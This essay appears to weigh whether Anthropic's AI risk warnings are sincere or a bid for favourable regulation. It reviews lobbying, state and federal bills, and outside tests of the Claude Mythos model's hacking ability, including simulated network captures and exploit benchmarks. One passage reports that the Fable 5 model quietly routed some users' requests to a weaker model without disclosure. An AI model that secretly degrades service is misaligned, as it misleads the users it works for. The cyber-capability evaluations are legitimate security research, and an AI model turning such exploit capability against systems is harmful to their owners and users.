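Large safety budgets are weaker evidence than they appear. Research that makes a model more obedient also makes it a better product, so a company that didn't believe its own warnings would still pay for some of it. Anthropic also has plenty of money. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by October, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A billion dollars for safety research would be about 0.125% of that commitment.

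Spending on safety is stronger evidence that a company believes its own warnings when it makes the product worse. Veiga reports that Anthropic put stronger safeguards into its latest models to restrict biological research that could help someone make weapons. These safeguards are likely to frustrate some honest biologists, who may switch to a competitor. A company that didn't believe its warnings would accept this loss only to avoid scandal or liability, though that is a fairly strong reason. Anthropic also told investors that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

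#### Letting outsiders in

A costly signal must hurt a company that exaggerates more than an honest one. Permanent access for independent evaluators, which Anthropic promised in September, meets this condition better than a budget does. An honest company loses little when evaluators confirm its warning, but a company that has exaggerated its model's powers to impress investors could lose a great deal, because the evaluators might report that the model is ordinary.

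It works less well against a company that downplays danger in one place and plays it up in another, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does. Such a company might welcome evaluators who confirm impressive abilities, but then it might try to delay a finding that its safeguards had failed.

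## Are the warnings a bid for favourable rules?

A company that warns of a catastrophe usually proposes rules to prevent it, and some critics think the company gives the warning to get the rules. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The leading companies tell officials that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. They propose licences, safety tests or audits for anyone who builds it.
3. Rich companies can easily afford to comply, but start-ups can't. Developers of *open-weight models*, which anyone may download, can't comply at all if the rules require them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model.
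4. These competitors shut down or never start, and the leading companies keep the market.

Many critics then conclude that the companies invented or exaggerated the danger.

Whether rules hurt small companies depends on the details. Suppose compliance costs every company $20 million a year (an invented figure). Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $67 billion a year, so it would spend 0.03% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40% and probably close. But if the rule applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, no company it covers would spend more than 4%. A proposal's size thresholds and exemptions are therefore worth checking early for anyone who suspects regulatory capture.

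### Who makes the argument

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, made this argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. A week earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Andreessen used Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to cast the executives as bootleggers who wanted a government-approved cartel. He argued separately that the danger was not real, because AI is not alive and has no goals of its own.

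Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also made this accusation on 29 October 2023, three days before a British summit on AI safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had written that corporate lobbying could not refute the case for extinction risk. LeCun replied that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were the ones lobbying, and that they were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". DailyAI also quotes his fear that a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet". He repeated the charge in November 2025 in response to an Anthropic report about espionage.

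Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, objected to proposals to license AI. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of extinction. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* adds that he called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. He did not oppose all regulation, but wanted it to be "thoughtful" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

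On 14 October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for state laws that were hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing".

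### What the companies asked for

Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 fits the argument well. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. No federal law required such a licence, so he was asking for stronger rules than OpenAI faced. He also told the senators that new laws should not hold back small companies or open-source models. That exemption would have protected start-ups only until they caught up with OpenAI, when they would have needed a licence too.

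*Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, the company had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The strictest duties would then fall on whoever used the system for something risky, such as a bank deciding on loans. Many of these customers are much smaller than OpenAI, so the proposal would have moved the burden onto smaller firms, though not onto its competitors.

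Altman's view of licensing also changed. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By July 2026, according to Axios, he wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Protection from competitors would have been just as valuable in 2025 as in 2023, so a fixed plan to shut them out doesn't explain the 2025 reversal. The Trump administration's hostility to regulation that year may explain it better.

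#### California

California's bill SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans and hire auditors, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although large companies that wanted expensive rules as a barrier should have liked it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the legislature adopted many of them, Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not fully endorse the bill.

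The bill could still have burdened open-weight developers, because they might have been responsible for what other people did with modified copies. But the most prominent of them, Meta, could afford lawyers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to let companies meet federal or European commitments instead. Two weeks after the signing, Sacks accused Anthropic of damaging start-ups, although the law exempts almost all of them from most of its duties.

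Amodei says in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Anthropic also supported disclosure laws in New York and Illinois. He says it had stopped at disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 which precautions would work, and stricter laws might have required pointless paperwork. The argument is reasonable, but it would also have suited a company that wanted to avoid stricter laws.

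#### Money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend. It opposes separate state rules for AI and supports candidates who favour a single, lighter national standard. Meta funds its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

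So most of the known money has gone towards weaker rules. Investors and executives who wanted strict regulation for protection would be unlikely to have spent it this way. Anthropic is the exception, which makes its proposals the most interesting test of whether the warnings are a bid for favourable rules.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Amodei had described that framework in his June essay, where he compared AI models to aircraft and asked for something like the Federal Aviation Administration. The draft was weaker than the essay's proposal in several places.

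| Subject | Amodei's June essay | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking a model | "unacceptable risks" in four areas | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
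| Who can block it | The government, with safeguards against political favouritism | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, and finds the draft much weaker. Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

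Amodei's own September forecast might not have met this test. Hundreds of billions of dollars of damage from a swarm of agents would easily exceed the $1 billion threshold, but a judge could well decide that a danger 6–12 months away was not imminent.

Anthropic's draft bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. These include the laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic had supported. The FRONTIER Act would override such laws too, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

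None of this would do much to shut out start-ups. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, warned that auditors without licences would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. That would be bad for safety, but start-ups could easily afford and complete such audits. The public, rather than start-ups, stood to lose, because it would have given up state protections for a federal power that was hard to use.

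Hashim thinks that Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already punished it. That motive explains the draft better than a wish to exclude competitors, since critics most disliked the clauses that limit what officials can do to a developer. He also credits the draft with being stronger than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

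The criticism was not simply hostility to Anthropic. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

Anthropic soon said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December Amodei went further, saying that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his staff had gone beyond their task, and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account may be true, but it is somewhat at odds with the October statement, in which the spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

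### The dispute over open-weight models

The old accusation that safety rules are meant to hurt open models returned in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, matched the best American ones, and its developer let anyone download it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how the industry divided over this.

On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that open models help American developers and defenders against hackers. He persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models. LeCun had earlier accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of trying to destroy open-source AI. Signing a letter takes little effort, and OpenAI still sells closed models, but the companies' public support makes it less likely that they have a joint plan to do so.

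Anthropic asked for stronger rules than the letter's signatories wanted. On 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. He did not ask for a complete ban on open models. Anthropic would benefit from these rules. Limits on distillation would make its own models harder to copy, and chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales.

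The capture argument is most plausible for rules on open models, but these models do create a special problem. If a company discovers that its closed model helps people make weapons, it can switch the model off, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Stricter testing before an irreversible release may therefore be sensible, even though it would also be good for Anthropic's business.

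A threshold could exempt small developers from such tests, and Amodei's June proposal covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. But the threshold would need regular revision, because as chips become cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models that exceed a fixed one. Sacks has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden these companies more than large ones. Axios makes a similar point about certification in general, saying that the leading companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it.

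### What studies of lobbying have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that the policy experts it interviewed about regulatory capture were more worried about weak rules than excessive ones. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with people in research, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe. The researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

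Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. The first reason no longer holds, given Anthropic's revenue since then, but the cost of training is still an obstacle.

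The interviewees described several ways in which companies influence policy:

- **Agenda-setting** (15 of 17 interviews) means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they think about them.
- **Advocacy** (13) includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners.
- **Academic capture** (10) works through research money and the promotion of particular researchers.
- **Information management** (9) means choosing what to tell officials and what to withhold.

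Warnings about extinction and claims that regulation would ruin innovation could both be forms of agenda-setting. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private, as OpenAI had been in Europe. Still, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviewees were a small group, found partly through personal referrals, and they gave their impressions before the fight over SB 1047.

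Newer evidence supports this. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what it classes as capture. The two most common justifications were ones a company uses when it is trying to avoid rules: that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15%.

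The count has weaknesses. The two people who read each article agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 before they discussed their differences. The list of 27 mechanisms includes playing down risks but has no separate entry for exaggerating them, so fear-based lobbying would have had to be counted under another heading, such as hype. And 75 of the articles come from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, before the warnings of 2026.

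*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) exam 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information, looking for signs that companies had gained control over regulation. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone give companies control, though they had no access to what companies said in private meetings.

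*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator, but it describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied in recent decades for regulation that would protect it from rivals. This is a concession, since evidence of such lobbying would have helped the paper's case.

### A bad rule and a real danger

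Suppose a critic found a memo proving that Anthropic wanted a particular rule because it would ruin a competitor. That would be a strong reason to distrust the rule and look for a better one. But the memo would provide almost no evidence about whether AI agents could take over the internet, because the company, like Yandle's bootleggers, would profit from the rule whether or not the danger was real.

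Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest *and* results from industry influence. On this definition, a critic has to show that a rule harms the public before calling it capture. Evidence of lobbying can explain how the rule came about, but it doesn't show that the rule is harmful. If a company's lobbying leads to a rule that benefits the public, that isn't capture.

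A rule that is a heavy burden on small companies is not necessarily designed to favour large ones. Small airlines have to maintain their aircraft too, because poor maintenance endangers their passengers just as much. If a start-up can build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the public has as much reason to want it tested as it has with OpenAI's models. Exempting small companies answers the charge that large companies are using regulation to shut out competitors, but it may leave the danger in place, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Legislators have to estimate how much safety an exemption threshold gives up and how much competition it preserves, and knowing the companies' motives doesn't help with either.

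Ng seems to accept much of this. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch, he lists several incentives to spread fear, including the chance to burden competitors with regulation. He then says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about a policy's effects, such as whether it would stifle open source. His worry about open source would deserve an answer even if everyone who disagreed with him were sincere.

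### Karpf's objection

Karpf reaches a conclusion close to the critics' without calling Amodei a liar. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. In his view, that much money weakens good intentions, so the company should not shape the rules that govern it.

He also says that Anthropic only asks for regulation that gives it an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. A former congressional staffer described the same tactic to Wei and colleagues, saying that a large company can get its existing practices written into law, avoid new spending and force its competitors to catch up. This pattern is weak evidence of a selfish motive, because a company that sincerely believed a precaution was necessary would also adopt it first and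 then ask for a law requiring it of everyone.

Karpf is more persuasive about Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees around them will eventually apply to join the company, and that matching those salaries would probably mean depending on funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

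A law could address part of this problem. The government could charge developers a fee, choose the evaluators itself and make evaluators wait a few years before taking a job at a company they had examined. Anthropic's leaked draft allows the developer to pay its evaluator directly, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Under that condition, an evaluator could still judge a company leniently in the hope of being hired again.

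Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers more aggressively, as its former chair Lina Khan has suggested. This would suit harms that have already happened to consumers, but it would be much less useful against a catastrophe, because a fine would come too late. Any regulator also needs people who understand the models, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who lack expertise tend to seek it from the dominant companies, which have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues recommend building that expertise inside government and funding outside research with non-industry money.

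In September Karpf predicted that Amodei's proposals would be "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". A month later Politico published an Anthropic draft whose provisions on evaluators and the power to block a model were weaker than those in Amodei's June essay. Amodei attributes the draft's faults to his staff. The company's next version will be a better test of Karpf's prediction, especially if it restores the government powers the essay proposed.

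## Was the warning about Claude Mythos borne out?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic warned about the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Arguments about a company's motives often stall because nobody can check its warning, but outsiders can test hacking ability. By mid-June, a government institute, a research group and several organisations that maintain important software had published what they found.

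### What Anthropic claimed

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Claude Mythos Preview, claims that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the model showed "a leap" in these skills. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wrote that the consequences "could be severe".

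Anthropic therefore had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing, offered the participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It still hoped to sell equally capable models widely once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous requests.

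*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provided the technical evidence the same day. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. The paper also reports that a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total.

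Anthropic also reported that the model found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems separate, but could not build a working exploit for it. It said that a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which it had showcased in its announcement, was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit. A company trying only to frighten people would have had little reason to include these details.

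Anthropic held back nearly everything else because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published *hashes* of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can therefore confirm that the company already had it in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so the deadline for anything reported by 7 April passed around 20 August. But the hashes don't show whether the flaws are serious, and there are too few of them to confirm a total in the thousands.

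That total was the weakest part of the April evidence. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that the model's 244-page system card contained no count of the vulnerabilities, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms. The technical post gave more detail. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The researchers extrapolated from these 198 reports to thousands, and acknowledged that they could not be certain about the rest.

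### Marketing or restraint?

OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026).

Anthropic did have something to sell. Once the credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it generated (a *token* is a fragment of text, often a short word). The credits may also have cost Anthropic much less than their stated value, because the company sets the price of its own model. In early June it filed confidentially for its share listing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

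Altman's remark is weak evidence about Mythos, because OpenAI competes for the same customers and he had a reason to belittle the warning whether or not it was accurate. OpenAI's own behaviour is better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a few weeks later the company offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. The public could use ordinary GPT-5.5, which had stricter safeguards. OpenAI would have had less reason to vet customers if it had thought the danger imaginary, though it may also have wanted the attention that a restricted model gets.

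Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, had no competing model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he bet that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say". He relied on Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, and on a friend in security who complained that outsiders could not test the model and did not know what part people had played in its discoveries. Those complaints were fair in April. Although Marcus doubted the capability claim, he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and concluded that governments should oversee such releases whether or not Mythos was as frightening as it sounded.

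Other outsiders found the warning credible. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on launch day that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me". Like Marcus, he was judging from Anthropic's own account.

### The government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has no model of its own to sell. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two ways AISI tested Mythos Preview. One was a set of puzzles in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles, and no model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

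The other test was closer to a real attack. The Institute built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", that takes 32 steps to capture completely. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result does not show how well it can attack the control systems.

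The Institute then received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives these results:

| Model | Captured "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their scores would differ by three or more in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests. A week earlier, Axios had reported GPT-5.5's score as two out of ten. The second column is somewhat better evidence that the newer Mythos was ahead, because no other model had completed "Cooling Tower".

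These results probably overstate what Mythos could do to a well-run company. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but said it did not know whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The tests may also understate the danger in one respect, because AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money might therefore do better.

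The Institute also found that progress had been quick before Mythos. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin, but they solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so the Institute could not measure accurately how far above the trend they were.

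### Seven months ahead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to answer that question in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index so that it could compare models that had taken different tests. It then drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and measured how far above the line Mythos Preview was.

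Mythos was an estimated seven months ahead of schedule. At the earlier pace of progress, a model this capable would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, so Mythos was very probably early, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The two intervals overlap slightly, although Epoch considered Mythos much better at developing exploits.

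Many people had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI found that some of them were describing an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 and had been used in some of the published tests. The version that Anthropic gave to the Glasswing partners in April was much stronger.

Others had compared the models on tests that were too easy to separate them. In June, OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Epoch suspects that faults in CyberGym keep even a perfect model well below 100%, so both scores may be close to the highest possible, and the benchmark can't show which model is better.

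Researchers published two harder tests in the month or so after the launch, and both showed clear differences between the models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report the results for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of that software using 21 of them. No other model did so with any of the flaws in the standard set-up, though one succeeded with two using its own special tools. On ExploitGym, a collection of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview built the intended exploit 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The benchmark's designers think only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded with a little over a quarter of the exploitable ones.

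Epoch's analysis was independent, but some of its data came from Anthropic. Much of Mythos's lead in the index came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Institute's simulated networks and SCONE-bench, a test that Anthropic helped to develop. Anthropic ran Mythos on all of these except the Institute's networks. The designers of ExploitBench checked Anthropic's results and transcripts, and a program does the scoring, which leaves little room to exaggerate. Mythos also led in the Institute's tests. Epoch's finding that Mythos was ahead is therefore more reliable than its figure of seven months.

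### Why finding flaws came out differently

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, but Epoch AI confirmed only the leap in exploitation.

One reason is that earlier models had much more room to improve at exploiting flaws than at finding them. A month before the launch, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and in the company's internal tests the model almost never built a working exploit by itself. The other reason is that no public benchmark was hard enough to measure how well the best models find flaws in source code. Epoch therefore had to judge from the number of flaws people reported, which depends on how hard they look.

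At 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number of recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 2.42 times its 2025 level in April and 3.62 times that level in May. But Anthropic had just offered these organisations and others up to $100 million worth of free searching, so more searching alone could explain the increase, even if the tool was no better than earlier ones.

Firefox's security fixes give a rough idea of how much the model and the system directing it each contributed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. In February and March, using Opus 4.6 and a new system for directing it, Mozilla fixed about 65 a month. In April, using Mythos, it fixed 423. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives these figures in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and concludes that the system and the model both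 made a large difference. That seems right, although Mozilla may also have searched harder in April.

#### curl

Mythos did much less for curl, where it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the tools his project already used. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools were very good.

It could also mean that curl had few flaws left. Security researchers have examined curl more thoroughly than almost any other program, and its developers had already used several AI scanners. If earlier checks had already caught nearly every flaw, even a much better tool would have found very few. The result is good evidence against the idea that Mythos can find serious flaws in any program, but it doesn't show how Mythos compares with older tools on software that has been checked less thoroughly.

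#### Small open models

The most widely quoted criticism came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when he gave them the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Critics including Marcus and Newport cited the result.

But Fort had made the task much easier. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he told the models which parts of the code to examine, described the kind of flaw to look for and added hints, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* also pointed out that the models identified all 18 flawed samples but reported flaws in 12 of 18 sound ones. If one in every 100 pieces of code had a serious flaw, a model with those error rates would flag the flawed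 piece and about 66 of the 99 sound ones, and a person would have to check them all.

Fort made a better argument in reply to such criticism. AISLE's full system, which uses widely available models, has found real, previously unknown flaws. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the company says it has reported 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and five in curl. Such discoveries are much stronger evidence than the test with hints because maintainers can confirm them. Fort also has a commercial motive, since AISLE sells this system and advertises it as a match for Mythos. AISLE's discoveries suggest that Anthropic's model was less exceptional at finding flaws than its announcement implied.

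#### Fewer false alarms

Where Mythos does seem to have helped is in sorting real flaws from imaginary ones. A model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves the people who maintain the software a lot of work. Both Cloudflare, an internet company in the programme, and curl's developers noted how few false alarms it raised. (The Glasswing participants received free credits, so their praise deserves some discount, but Stenberg was hardly trying to please Anthropic.)

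The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was probably accurate. By 22 May Mythos had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, judging about 91% to be real and confirming 62%, or more than 1,000, as serious. Anthropic projected a total of nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That may be too high, because the company had said in April that it sent the most severe reports for review first, so the rest could be less serious. But its partners separately reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

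### The public release

On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on general sale. Two months earlier, it had said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune that the company was "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

This fits what Anthropic had said in April, when it made better safeguards the condition for a wide release. It fits much less well with the delay's other purpose, which was to give defenders time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%. Fable 5 went on sale 18 days later. Unless maintainers became much faster in that time, most of the flaws were still unfixed, and the public was relying on the safeguards.

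Some of those safeguards also protected Anthropic's business. Fable 5 quietly passed certain requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. Users found this detail in a 319-page system card, and after complaints the company apologised and made the switch visible. It cited national security as a reason for the restriction, along with its terms, which forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems.

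Anthropic kept the most capable versions restricted. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, went only to small groups of vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic opened a broader scheme for security professionals, who still had to apply. The restrictions lasted longer than a publicity stunt would have needed, although selling a premium product to selected customers can also be good business.

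*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that an export control order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after the June release, and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. OpenAI meanwhile went ahead with its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Axios could not establish why the government treated the two companies differently. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings contributed to the order, but if they did, they hurt its business.

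### Real attacks

The warning was about damage, and there is little evidence of that. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published after the April announcement, found that criminals and hostile states were mainly using AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply, such as writing deceptive emails. In the most representative case, one person used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into nine Mexican government agencies, but directed every stage of the attack himself. Attacks that AI carried out alone were still rare, and models could do far more in a laboratory than attackers were using them to do.

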